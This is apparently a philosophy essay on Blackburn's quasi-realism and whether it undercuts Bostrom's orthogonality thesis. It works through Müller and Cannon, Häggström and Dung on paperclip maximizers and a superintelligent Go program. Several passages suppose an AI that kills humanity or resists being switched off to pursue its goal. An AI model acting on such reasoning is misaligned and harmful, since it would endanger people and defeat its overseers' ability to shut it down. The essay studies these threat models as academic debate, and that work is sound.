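Lu blurs this difference by treating moral capacities, including the intention to do what is right, as an essential benchmark for artificial general intelligence. By that standard, a paperclip maximizer with no moral intentions would not qualify as a general intelligence, however well it planned. People can use the term that way, but they would then need another word for the maximizer's ability to plan.

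## Moral truth, error and disagreement for a quasi-realist

Blackburn developed quasi-realism to answer critics who suspect that expressivists cannot mean much by their moral claims. An expressivist will want to call a paperclip maximizer's goal terrible, for example, but if the word only expresses her opposition, and the maximizer does not share it, there seems to be nothing more to say. Blackburn argues that an expressivist can say that a goal really is terrible and would be terrible even if nobody minded it. He also thinks she can admit that some of her own moral views may be mistaken.

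### From disapproval to truth

Suppose a woman watches a man beat an exhausted horse and says, "Cruelty is wrong." A quasi-realist can get from her disapproval to talk of moral truth by relying on minimalism, which Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, extends from truth to beliefs and properties:

1. "Cruelty is wrong" expresses the woman's disapproval of cruelty (expressivism).
2. Calling a sentence true adds nothing to it, so "It is true that cruelty is wrong" expresses the same disapproval (minimalism about truth).
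3. A sentence expresses a belief if it can be true, so she believes that cruelty is wrong (minimalism about belief).
4. A thing has a property if we can ascribe that property to it with a true sentence, so cruelty has the property of being wrong (minimalism about properties).

The quasi-realist never has to detect a moral fact. If she is entitled to say that cruelty is wrong, she is also entitled to say that it is true, and really a fact, that cruelty is wrong. Blackburn calls this series of steps "Ramsey's ladder", after F. P. Ramsey, and says that the ladder is horizontal, because she claims no more at the last step than at the first.

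Step 3 may look like a surrender, since expressivists began by denying that moral judgments are beliefs. They can answer that they denied only that these judgments represent moral facts, and that "belief" in step 3 has a thinner meaning. (Whether the thicker meaning survives once "fact" and "represent" receive the same treatment is a further problem.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* calls this appeal to minimalism the fast track to quasi-realism, because once expressivists are entitled to call moral claims "true", they can say much else that sounds realist without further explanation. On the slow track, they explain each kind of realist-sounding sentence separately. Blackburn has needed the slow track too, partly because minimalism alone does not explain how "wrong" works in an "if" clause.

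Minimalism also leaves open which moral sentences are true. The man with the whip could go through the same four steps starting from "Horses are there to be beaten." The woman will call his sentence false because of what he is doing to the horse, not because of minimalism.

### If everyone approved

According to speaker subjectivism, the woman's sentence reports her own disapproval. Jussi Suikkanen points out in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* (2009) that this theory of meaning leads to the moral theory that an act is wrong if and only if I disapprove of it. It seems to follow that cruelty would become acceptable if I came to like it. Many people suspect that expressivism has the same consequence.

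Blackburn's answer depends on how we read a sentence such as "Dogfighting would be wrong even if we all approved of it." If a drug in the water supply made everyone enjoy dogfights, people would sincerely say that dogfighting is fine. But a speaker who considers that situation now, before taking the drug, judges it by her current attitudes. She objects to the dogs' suffering, and they would suffer as much as ever. So her sentence expresses disapproval of dogfighting in the imagined case too.

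In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn explains the point in terms of sensibilities, which turn beliefs into attitudes. Someone who says that dogfighting would be fine if everyone enjoyed it endorses a sensibility on which everyone's enjoyment is enough to make it acceptable. Most of us oppose having such a sensibility. Streumer describes the attitude as disapproval of doing something in circumstances in which we do not disapprove of it. He credits Mark van Roojen with observing that we could express the same attitude by saying that it is wrong to do it in those circumstances. The claim that something would be wrong even if we all approved of it is therefore an ordinary moral claim.

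On this reading, some things still depend on what people think. Arriving an hour late for dinner is rude in some places and polite in others, and most people would agree that it would stop being rude if nobody minded. Blackburn treats deciding which wrongs depend on our reactions as part of moral thinking.

A critic may say that Blackburn has changed the subject, because she asked whether wrongness depends on our minds and he gave her a moral opinion about dogfighting. He can reply that her question is ambiguous. She may be asking why people *think* dogfighting is wrong, which he would explain by their attitudes and how they acquired them, or why it *is* wrong, which he would explain by what it does to the dogs. Wrongness would depend on us only if the answer to the second question mentioned our attitudes.

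Realists will insist that expressing disapproval cannot answer the further question of what wrongness is. *Defending Moral Mind-Independence* examines Neil Sinclair's argument that expressivists are committed to rejecting subjectivism, and concludes that this defence does not fully succeed. Even so, Blackburn's reading seems to show that an expressivist need not accept that dogfighting would become fine if we all took the drug. But it gives her no special advantage over people who have taken the drug, since they can say, just as grammatically, that dogfighting would be fine even if everyone objected.

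### Being wrong oneself

Suppose a farmer thinks it is permissible to take calves from their mothers, but adds that he might be mistaken. If his view is an attitude, it is not obvious what he is worried about. Blackburn answers that the farmer fears he would abandon the view if his outlook improved, perhaps because he knew more about cows or thought about them when he did not need the money. Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) calls this the orthodox quasi-realist strategy for making sense of such doubts.

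In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan grants that this explains many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it fails for fundamental errors, which are mistaken views that would survive every change their holders would count as an improvement. In outline, the argument is:

1. For the farmer, to think that he is mistaken is to think that some improvement would lead him to give up his view.
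2. Suppose that his view is stable, so that no change he would count as an improvement would lead him to give it up.
3. Then he must conclude that his view is not mistaken.
4. Caligula's view that torture is fine may be just as stable, because he would count nothing that turned him against torture as an improvement.
5. The farmer thinks that torture is wrong, so he thinks that Caligula is mistaken.
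6. So the farmer must hold that Caligula can be fundamentally mistaken and that he himself cannot.

Anyone else who accepts the quasi-realist account can run the argument with himself in the farmer's place, including Caligula.

Part of this asymmetry is harmless, since nobody can sensibly say, "It is raining, but I am wrong about that." But someone can think that one of her beliefs about the weather may be false even though nothing would persuade her to give it up, because the rain does not depend on what would persuade her. Egan argues that a quasi-realist cannot think the same of her own moral views.

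Blackburn replied in "Truth and *A Priori* Possibility" (2009) that quasi-realism does not commit him to such a guarantee. His account of mind-independence helps explain why. Given minimalism about truth, the guarantee amounts to sentences such as "If I am stably convinced that I may take the calves, then I may take them." That is a moral claim, and a bad one, because it makes the answer depend on the farmer's convictions when it should depend on the cows. A quasi-realist can reject it for the same reason she rejects the idea that dogfighting would be fine if everyone enjoyed it.

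This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that Blackburn can no longer treat error as only instability under improvement, and he has to explain what the farmer's remaining doubt is. Perhaps it is a general distrust of himself. The farmer knows that some of his ancestors owned slaves with a clear conscience, and that he acquired his views in much the same way they acquired theirs. He can take seriously the possibility that his granddaughter will look back on him as he looks back on them, even if he can't say what she would understand that he doesn't.

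*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats Egan's objection as a charge of smugness and argues that we can weaken it by considering what is wrong with being smug. This fits the farmer, who shows he is not smug by considering his granddaughter's opinion. A realist will still object that the farmer's distrust is not the same as the possibility that he is wrong. The quasi-realist has explained how the farmer can sincerely say that he may be fundamentally mistaken, but has not described a fact that would make him mistaken.

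### "In my ethics"

Critics of the orthogonality thesis sometimes take it to imply that all goals are equally good. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) consider whether this idea could rescue the argument that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. They think a machine with sufficiently general intelligence could reflect on its goals. Someone who denies this might claim that there is nothing to reflect on because "any goal is as good as any other". On this view, the machine would need a higher goal to compare two goals, and that higher goal would be just as arbitrary.

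According to Müller and Cannon, those who warn about AI would then have to say that human extinction is a risk only "in my ethics". It might be a good outcome in someone else's ethics, and the two people would be unable even to discuss who was right. Müller and Cannon add that nobody who makes the argument for risk has openly stated or justified this assumption.

Bostrom's thesis does not depend on the assumption. It concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, and a claim about what can occur together implies nothing about what is good. For example, people of any height can be murderers, but it does not follow that murder is as good as other activities.

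An expressivist who said that any goal is as good as any other would be expressing indifference between curing the sick and torturing them. That is a moral position, and an appalling one, so she rejects it. Müller and Cannon are right that she needs standards to compare goals, but every possible agent need not share them. She can use the standards she already has, and revise them by testing them against one another and against what other people say.

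She also doesn't have to add "in my ethics". Her sentence expresses opposition to human extinction, so someone who welcomes extinction can't agree with it. Adding those words would turn it into a description of her moral outlook, such as an anthropologist might give, and he could agree with that.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the passage about "my ethics" a "pretty bad straw man". Häggström, a mathematician who has written widely on AI risk, is very sceptical about moral realism, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He cites a 2018 podcast interview with Blackburn, who is as certain as realists such as Derek Parfit that one must not stomp babies, but says that they often seem to do little more than thump the table and add "it is true that" to the claim.

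People who worry about AI do debate whether human extinction would be bad, as one disagreement between the two papers shows. Müller and Cannon say that those who warn of the risk never hold that extinction might be ethically best and yet sad for humans. Häggström answers that Bostrom comes close to this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize pleasure, is the objective moral truth. A superintelligence might then have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which it converts the rest of the accessible universe but leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals. He discusses this under a realist assumption, but an expressivist could argue for or against the compromise without accepting realism.

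### A machine that only wants to win at Go

Häggström's reply about "my ethics" fits badly with how he handles another of his opponents' examples. Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent successor to a program that plays the board game Go. Those who warn about AI suppose that it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they seem to suppose that it could not arrive at other thoughts, including these two:

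- "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal."
- "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, everything else being equal."

Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to draw the line there. Häggström replies that a thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that humans can, so both thoughts are weakly accessible to it. But intelligence also involves avoiding false conclusions, so the claim that the moon is made of green cheese should become less strongly accessible as a thinker improves.

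He then argues that the claim about killing all humans is like the one about cheese. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, its utility is zero, so the claim that it has negative utility is "simply false". For similar reasons, the claim about promises is also false from the machine's perspective.

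This reading makes the words' meaning depend on the thinker's goals, so it is a form of speaker subjectivism. The reading is partly defensible for "utility", since decision theorists use the word for a score that reflects an agent's own preferences. But Müller and Cannon clearly mean something moral, and "better" in the sentence about promises has no such technical use. If "better" meant "better for winning at Go" when the machine used it and "better for my goals" when a human did, the machine and the human could never contradict each other about promises.

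Häggström asks whether he has assumed subjectivism without justification. He then considers meanings of "negative utility" that do not depend on the machine's goal, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments or a fall in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could easily discover that killing everyone has negative utility in either sense, but it would have no reason to care. He therefore turns to moral realism as his opponents' most promising response.

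Blackburn, whom he cites in a footnote, offers another option. An expressivist says that killing everyone is bad, and that this is true. Her sentence does not describe her goals, the machine's goals or the number of broken commandments. If the machine judges that killing everyone is not bad, it is mistaken. If it makes no moral judgments at all, it still fails to accept something true.

Häggström's conclusion about the machine's behaviour survives this change, but his explanation does not. The machine does not reject the claim because it is too clever to believe falsehoods, as it would with the claim about cheese. To accept that killing everyone is bad, on an expressivist account, it would have to be against killing everyone, and nothing about playing Go well requires that. So it can consider the thought, explain why humans accept it and still not accept it. (Whether missing a moral truth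 is a failure of intelligence depends on what moral knowledge is.)

### Whether this is relativism under another name

When two people make conflicting moral judgments, relativists typically hold that each may be true relative to that person's standards. Horgan and Timmons (2006), in *Expressivism, yes! Relativism, no!*, deny that expressivists have to agree. As Suikkanen reports, they class speaker subjectivism as a version of relativism. For the subjectivist, a moral sentence describes something that varies with the speaker. On an expressivist account, the sentence gives no such description, so nothing in it could be true relative to one speaker and false relative to another. Someone who calls a moral judgment true is taking a moral position.

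In Streumer's example, Fred disapproves of lying and Susan tolerates it. To call both judgments true, an expressivist would have to disapprove of lying and also tolerate it. If she disapproves of lying, she will say that Fred is right and Susan is wrong. If she has no view about lying, she will not call either judgment true. Since no view of lying would let her call both true, she has a good answer to anyone who accuses her of treating all moral opinions as equally correct.

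A critic can grant this and describe the situation as it would look to a visitor who has no moral attitudes and studies the humans and the Go machine. She records that the humans call their judgment true, and that the machine, which by now makes moral judgments, calls its own true. If expressivism is right, nothing else she could record would show which side is correct.

Streumer makes this precise with a distinction from John MacFarlane. Suppose we assess everyone's judgments from our own standpoint. If ours is accurate, the machine's is not, and expressivists who accept minimalism may be able to guarantee this. Now suppose we assess our judgment from our standpoint and the machine's from its own. Realists who believe in moral facts over and above descriptive ones hold that even then the two judgments cannot both be accurate. Streumer says these realists will deny that expressivists can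 guarantee this, and he groups expressivism and relativism as forms of "perspectivalism".

An expressivist might answer that calling a judgment accurate from the machine's standpoint means only that it fits the machine's attitudes. She already allows that Caligula's judgments fit his attitudes, and she does not think this makes him right in any way. That seems a fair reply to the charge that she treats both sides as correct. It does not give the critic something other than a moral stance to decide between the two sides, but Horgan and Timmons can reject relativism without providing that.

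### A realist who borrows the same replies

If these replies work for expressivists, reductive realists may be able to use them too. Reductive realists hold that wrongness exists and is a property that we could also pick out with purely descriptive words. Streumer starts from the crudest version, speaker subjectivism, on which "is wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. This view seems to make both Fred's judgment and Susan's true.

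Streumer repairs it in two steps. First, he copies Blackburn's treatment of dogfighting. A speaker who says that dogfighting would still be wrong if we did not think so ascribes another descriptive property to it, that of being such that she disapproves of it even for circumstances in which she does not disapprove of it. Her sentence is true if she has this attitude. Second, he takes "whoever uses the word" to mean the person assessing whether the judgment is true, whoever made it. Fred therefore finds Susan's judgment false because of his own disapproval, and she finds his false because of her own toleration.

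The table applies the three accounts to the Go machine, assuming it tolerates killing everyone and judges that this is not bad.

| Account | What a human does by saying "Killing everyone is bad" | Whether the machine's judgment is true |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker subjectivism | Reports her own disapproval | True, since it correctly reports the machine's attitude |
| Expressivism with minimalism | Expresses her disapproval | False, as anyone who disapproves of killing everyone will say |
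| Streumer's repaired reductive realism | Ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever assesses the judgment | False when she assesses it, true when the machine does |

Häggström could use this repair. He says the claim about promises is false "from the perspective of" the machine. A reductive realist who follows Streumer can accept this and still call the claim true when she assesses it herself. But Häggström would have to withdraw "simply false" for the claim about killing everyone, since he presumably disapproves of killing everyone.

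Streumer doubts that any important difference remains between the repaired view and quasi-realism. He imagines two communities in which people have the same attitudes, make the same moral claims and call the same sentences true. Quasi-realism is correct in one, and his repaired view is correct in the other. If you lived in one of these communities, you could not find out which by asking people whether lying is wrong *because* they disapprove of it, since people in both would say no and mention the damage lying does to trust.

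The two communities might differ in motivation, since people in the quasi-realist community who judge that lying is wrong disapprove of it, while people in the other only believe that they do. Streumer thinks this difference would probably be too small to detect, because a plausible expressivist must allow that people sometimes lack the motivation to act on their judgments. That is fair for human beings, who are seldom badly wrong about what they disapprove of. It is less clear for a machine, which might falsely believe that it disapproves of killing. If moral judgments are beliefs about one's own attitudes, this machine judges that killing is wrong without being against it, but an expressivist would deny that it has made that judgment.

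But the difference would not help a critic of Bostrom's thesis. On Streumer's repaired view, a Go machine that knew itself perfectly would believe that it disapproves of whatever it disapproves of. If it disapproved only of losing, this self-knowledge would give it no other moral beliefs and no new goals.

Streumer accepts that his argument can be turned around, and that some realists will say that if these moves can clear even a crude subjectivist of relativism, something must be wrong with the moves. This seems too quick as an objection to expressivism, since the repaired view is no longer crude once it gives up the claim that made Fred and Susan both right. But Streumer's argument does show that expressivists achieve nothing special by being able to say "true", "mistaken" and "wrong whatever anyone thinks", and that realists who want something more must use more than those words to explain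 what it is.

### Answering a coherent machine

Suppose that a paperclip maximizer does have moral attitudes. It is ashamed when it wastes steel, it resents others who waste steel, and its plans are fully coherent. It says that steel ought to become paperclips, and that this would be true even if every human objected. It also accepts, as Blackburn's quasi-realism allows, that it may be mistaken.

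The expressivist can still say that its goal is terrible, that it is mistaken about what steel is for, and that it would be mistaken even if it persuaded everyone. She need not weaken this to "terrible for us". She can also urge other people to stop it, including those who have never thought about metaethics. But, as with Caligula, she cannot accuse it of contradicting itself or promise that it would change its mind if it thought for longer.

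A quasi-realist may wonder whether she should defer to an AI much more intelligent than she is. That depends on what it tells her. If it shows her that insects suffer in ways she had never suspected, she has good reason to reconsider how she treats them, because she already trusts better information about suffering to improve her views. If it reports only that it has reflected for a thousand years and still prefers paperclips to people, she has no reason to defer, because she does not trust reflection that began with a love of paperclips.

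## The argument from moral knowledge to moral goals

A quasi-realist who says that cruelty really is wrong will usually add that she knows it is. This gives critics of Bostrom's thesis an opening. If there are things to know about right and wrong, a superintelligence should know them better than we do, and according to internalists, whoever makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it. With the paperclip maximizer as the test case, the argument runs like this:

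1. There are moral truths, for instance that it is wrong to kill people to make paperclips.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system knows these truths.
3. Whoever knows a moral truth makes the corresponding moral judgment.
4. Whoever makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it.
5. In a sufficiently intelligent system, this motivation is strong enough to govern its final goals.
6. So no sufficiently intelligent system has final goals that morality forbids.

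Häggström discusses a shorter version, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act accordingly. He calls the second requirement "moral cognitivism", though that term usually means the view that moral judgments are beliefs. He calls the third "moral internalism", but it is much stronger than the usual view of that name because it combines premises 4 and 5. He accepts that if all three hold, most of his case for worrying about a paperclip maximizer fails, since the machine would presumably give up paperclips. He doubts that they do hold, and remarks on how benign a universe would be if its laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good.

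His second requirement does not establish premise 2, because an agent that *can* learn something may never do so. A brilliant mathematician could learn the name of every river in Peru, but she probably hasn't, because she has no use for it. Dung states a similar argument on his opponents' behalf and moves straight from the claim that moral truths are knowable to the claim that a superintelligence would know them. Anyone who relies on that step has to explain why a superintelligence would try to learn moral truths.

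### What an expressivist can grant

Expressivists can accept premise 1 without discovering anything about the universe, because minimalism about truth lets anyone with moral opinions call them true. They can also accept premise 3, since nobody knows that it is raining without thinking that it is raining, and moral knowledge seems to be the same. *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism* (Sinclair and Chamberlain 2022) describes a minimal kind of belief that quasi-realists can allow, a stance that has logical consequences and that people can support, dispute and undermine. For an expressivist, a moral belief of this kind is an attitude or plan, so she will say that nobody knows killing is wrong without being against killing. She will normally accept premise 4 as well. Blackburn and Gibbard both allow for people whose moral judgments leave them unmoved, but supposing for now that there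 are no such exceptions helps the critics' case.

Premises 3 and 4 make premise 2 harder for the critics to establish. If knowing that killing is wrong requires judging that it is, and judging this requires being motivated not to kill, then a machine with no such motivation does not know that killing is wrong, whatever else it knows. So nobody can first establish that the machine has this knowledge and then infer that it has the motivation, because establishing the knowledge requires already knowing something about what motivates the machine.

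Dung makes this point about internalism in general. He imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism, the version without exceptions, is compatible with this scenario. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment, which Dung notes is not comforting. Similarly, the fact that no bachelor can have a wife does not prevent bachelors from marrying, but only means that we stop calling them bachelors when they do.

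Dung adds that amoralists fail to make genuine moral judgments because their words aren't connected to motivation, not because they lack intelligence. This may be slightly overstated, because if Railton is right about how moral learning and other learning depend on each other, intelligent systems might tend to develop that connection. But that would be a discovery about learning, which internalism by itself gives no reason to expect, so critics need separate evidence that intelligent machines make moral judgments.

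### Crediting someone with knowledge

Expressivists also explain what we are doing when we say that someone knows a moral truth. Blackburn's explanation uses the idea of improvement, which he also uses to make sense of moral doubt. A woman who says "I know that it is wrong to torture prisoners" condemns torture and denies that any improvement in her outlook would change her mind. Likewise, if she says that her brother knows torture is wrong, she shares his judgment and thinks that no improvement in his outlook would overturn it.

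This test depends on what she counts as an improvement. Suppose her brother takes a job in a prison, and after a year among the guards he no longer objects to beatings. He says experience has made him realistic, and she says it has corrupted him. They may agree about everything that happened that year. When she calls the change a corruption, she is expressing her own standards for how people should come by their moral views.

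Gibbard's account in *Thinking How to Live* uses plans instead. *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists* (Duval and Côté-Bouchard 2023) explains that, on this account, someone who says "Mary knows that it is raining" expresses a plan to rely on Mary's judgment in his decisions, so he will take an umbrella because she says it is raining. The account extends easily to morality. A man who says that his sister knows when a joke is cruel plans to be guided by her, so if she winces when he tries out a joke, he will leave it out of his speech.

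Ridge adds a belief to this, as he does for moral judgments. On his view, the man endorses certain ways of forming opinions, such as looking out of the window to check the weather. The man also believes that Mary formed her opinion in one of those ways, or in a way that is close enough or better informed.

Kappel (2010), in *Expressivism about Knowledge and the Value of Knowledge*, describes in more detail what we approve of when we credit someone with knowledge. Roughly, we hold that she should treat the matter as settled, stop investigating it, and act without allowing for the possibility that she is wrong. Knowledge therefore differs from justified opinion, since we can think that a doctor has good grounds for her diagnosis and still want her to order another test. Kappel imagines someone who reaches a true belief by a method that is 85 percent reliable in her circumstances. If we say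 that she knows, we express the view that her position is good enough, rather than report a further fact about her. What is good enough surely varies with what is at stake. Reliability of 85 percent might be enough for a belief about the weather, but few of us would let a machine with that reliability stop checking whether it may kill someone.

On these accounts, therefore, someone who asserts premise 2 both describes the machine as making certain moral judgments and endorses those judgments as right and reliable. Suppose a machine condemns killing animals for food. A vegetarian says that the machine knows such killing is wrong, while a butcher says that it is mistaken. They could agree on every detail of how the machine works and how it reached its verdict, and still disagree about whether it has moral knowledge.

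If Gibbard is right, accepting premise 2 in full generality means planning to defer on moral questions to anything intelligent enough. Most people would want to know more about a machine before adopting that plan, including what goals it started with. The plan would also be useless if the machine had no moral judgments, because planning to rely on its opposition to killing does not make it oppose killing.

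Duval and Côté-Bouchard argue that if claims about knowledge and justification express states like plans, those states should motivate something, and it is hard to say what. If the thought "I ought to believe that it is raining" could move me to believe it the way an intention moves my eyes to the left, I could form beliefs at will, and most philosophers deny that anyone can. Some expressivists could reply that the thought motivates in a looser way, but Duval and Côté-Bouchard find this relation obscure. A cognitivist can simply say that one belief leads to another by inference. Duval and Côté-Bouchard develop what they consider the most promising response for expressivists, but leave open whether it works.

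If no response works, "knows" may describe a person after all. Critics of Bostrom's thesis would gain little from this, because knowing that killing is wrong would still require judging that it is. Someone can be an expressivist about "wrong" but not about "knows", and on that view a machine that is not against killing still does not judge that killing is wrong.

Blackburn also has a more practical idea of moral knowledge. On the opening page of *Ruling Passions*, quoted by Lacewing (2016) on the website AskPhilosophers, he says that ethical knowledge, if it exists, is a matter of knowing how to act, "more than knowing that anything is the case". This does not seem to help the critics, even though a superintelligence would presumably be good at learning how to do things. If moral know-how is only a skill, a paperclip maximizer could have it and use it to get more steel, just as a swindler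 may know exactly how to comfort a widow and do so to get her savings. If it also includes being disposed to act well, then anyone who credits the machine with moral know-how is already assuming that it has decent motives.

### What a machine learns from dealing with people

Whether premise 2 is plausible also depends on what "intelligent" means. If it means instrumental intelligence, the skill at prediction and planning that Bostrom has in mind, critics need a reason to think that this skill leads to moral knowledge.

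The best reason to think a capable machine would need moral knowledge may be that it has to predict people. A machine whose goal is to acquire the world's steel has to anticipate what the steel's owners will do, which depends partly on their moral views. For example, one foundry owner has never broken a promise and will deliver on Friday even if she loses money. A machine that doesn't understand this about her will make worse plans. Such cases are common, so one might conclude that a machine must know a good deal about morality to deal successfully with people. If moral knowledge motivates, the machine would then be motivated to treat them well.

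But the machine only has to know that the owner *thinks* it wrong to break promises. It can learn this in the way that an atheist learns which days a devout colleague won't work. The atheist may come to know the rules, including the exceptions, better than his colleague does, without thinking that anyone ought to follow them. He would be making a religious judgment only if he accepted the rules himself. Similarly, the machine could predict all of the owner's scruples without having any of its own.

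The critics could answer that the machine can't fully understand people's moral views without knowing why they hold them, and that the explanation must eventually mention moral truths. Evolutionary accounts give some reason to doubt this. According to Sinclair and Chamberlain, the belief that incest is wrong probably spread because it motivated our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, not because it accurately described a moral fact. A full explanation of one person's opinions would also have to include her upbringing, culture and psychology, but Sinclair and Chamberlain think it plausible that moral facts play no part in those either. If so, a machine could know exactly why the foundry owner keeps her promises without judging that she is right to keep them.

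### Putting morality into the definition

Critics can avoid these difficulties by using a broader notion of intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Ethics is surely a domain of interest, so if outperforming us in it includes judging correctly what is right and wrong, premise 2 is true by definition.

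But, as with Lu's moral benchmark for general intelligence, this has no bearing on which machines people could build. Suppose a guild defines a master locksmith as someone who can open any lock and never steals. Then no master locksmith is a burglar, but our houses may still be unsafe, because there may be people who can open any lock and do steal, whom the guild doesn't call master locksmiths. Likewise, a machine might surpass us at engineering, finance, war and persuasion but be indifferent to killing. It would not be a superintelligence on the broad definition, but it could still kill us in pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips.

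A more modest definition would require an intelligent system to be able to *reason* well about ethics but not to share our conclusions. Dung's superintelligence that writes the best ethics papers without caring about their conclusions would qualify, and an expressivist can explain how it manages this. Much of ethics is working out what a set of norms implies, whether the norms fit together and how they apply to new cases. Someone can do this for norms she does not accept, as a lawyer in London can work out what French law requires. We might learn a lot from a machine with this ability, such as which of our practices we would condemn if we were consistent. But it would not thereby accept those norms, so on an expressivist account it would not have the knowledge that premises 3 and 4 are about.

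Premise 2 therefore lacks support on the instrumental definition. On the broad definition it is true, but the dangerous machine is still possible. To escape this dilemma, critics would have to show that a machine capable enough to threaten our existence must also have the moral part of general intelligence.

### Müller and Cannon on stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon examine an argument for AI risk that has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They believe that both premises are true on the right interpretation, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. They think that to get out of control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is human-like intelligence but more of it, whereas Bostrom's thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence.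 If they are right, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument.

Müller and Cannon support their view of general intelligence by pointing to human beings. A man raised to care only about counting grains of sand could still ask himself whether this was worth doing, and stop. People quite often reflect on their goals in this way, revise them, and act on the revisions. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a being with far greater cognitive abilities could not do the same.

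They also argue that a machine without this ability would not threaten humanity's existence, though they accept that it could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A chess program, for example, has no information about the world beyond the board. To become an existential risk, it would have to look beyond the game and realize that it needs electricity, that its opponent has weaknesses, and that people can switch it off. As with their Go machine, Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a program with this much insight could not also ask whether winning matters.

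They illustrate the widening with two human examples. An adult playing chess with a young child may reflect that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. In the second example, a foot soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

The example of the general seems to help their opponents. Her view is much wider than the soldier's, but she gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and nothing she notices makes her question that aim. The chess program that secures its electricity supply is like her. The adult does set aside the aim of winning, but she does so because she cares about the child. If she cared only about winning, she could understand how much the child would enjoy a victory and still checkmate him. So a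 wider view can reveal more considerations, but whether they change one's aims depends on whether one cares about them.

Müller and Cannon consider the reply that a machine might have moral insight but no moral motivation. They object that defenders of this reply must show that such insight is possible, that a superintelligent AI could lack motivation, and that an AI without motivation would be an existential risk. The last two demands seem misplaced, because the paperclip maximizer has plenty of motivation, all of it directed at paperclips. Müller and Cannon also compare a lack of moral motivation to weakness of will, but a weak-willed man who breaks his diet wants to keep it and gives in to a stronger desire, whereas the maximizer has not given in to anything. A strict expressivist internalist denies that moral insight without motivation is possible, and concludes that the maximizer lacks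 moral insight.

### Judging a goal by the goal one has

Häggström replies to the argument about reflection by considering the ways a machine might fail to change its goals. He rejects the possibility that it might be unable to reflect on them, since a superintelligence can do whatever humans can. He also rejects the possibility that it might revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design, but he thinks it would very rarely revise them.

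He asks us to imagine a paperclip maximizer that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard for comparing the two goals is still the number of paperclips. In nearly every situation, keeping its present goal will lead to more paperclips than switching.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's stories, a more powerful AI captures the maximizer, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It can therefore revise a final goal when it has reason to, but the reason comes from the goal it is giving up.

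The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't outgrow its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems really are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found an aim that was worthier by some more fundamental standard. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and the Tall Order implies that it cannot.

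An expressivist can answer Lindenfors without that assumption. The expressivist agrees that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, but holds that judging this means caring more about ecosystems or accepting norms that put them first. The machine can find out how a wetland filters water, how many species live there and how much people would miss them. It can know all this without putting the wetland first, because that also depends on how it responds to the facts. Some superintelligent machine might respond as Lindenfors hopes, but it would do so because of a disposition it already had or acquired along the way. Lindenfors would need a further reason to think that intelligence brings this disposition.

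### What reflection can change

Even on an expressivist view, reflection can still change what a person cares about. A hospital manager, for example, might want to treat the sick, be fair and keep costs down. She looks into her waiting list and finds that patients who complain get treated sooner than those who suffer quietly. Dismayed, she reorganizes the list. She then spends a week on the wards, and what she sees makes her care less about costs. By the end, her priorities have changed and she may have a new goal or two. At each stage, she took notice of what she found because of something she already cared about.

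A machine with a similar mixture of concerns could change in similar ways, and its designers might not foresee where it would end up. Müller and Cannon mention that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Their argument is strongest for machines with several concerns, which do not fit well with Häggström's model of a machine that measures every alternative against one exact standard. Häggström also suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion about what we want. That may be true of someone who keeps taking up a new purpose in life, but it seems wrong about the manager, who knew she wanted several things and found them hard to combine.

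Müller and Cannon would need more than this, however, because reflection can resolve a conflict in either direction. Suppose a version of Caligula enjoys torturing people but is sometimes troubled by pity. After long thought, he decides that the pity is a weakness left over from childhood and trains himself out of it. His aims are now more unified, but he is a worse person. A machine with mostly harmless goals and a few dangerous ones might likewise become safe through reflection, or it might become more dangerous, depending on which of its concerns were stronger and what it thought about them.

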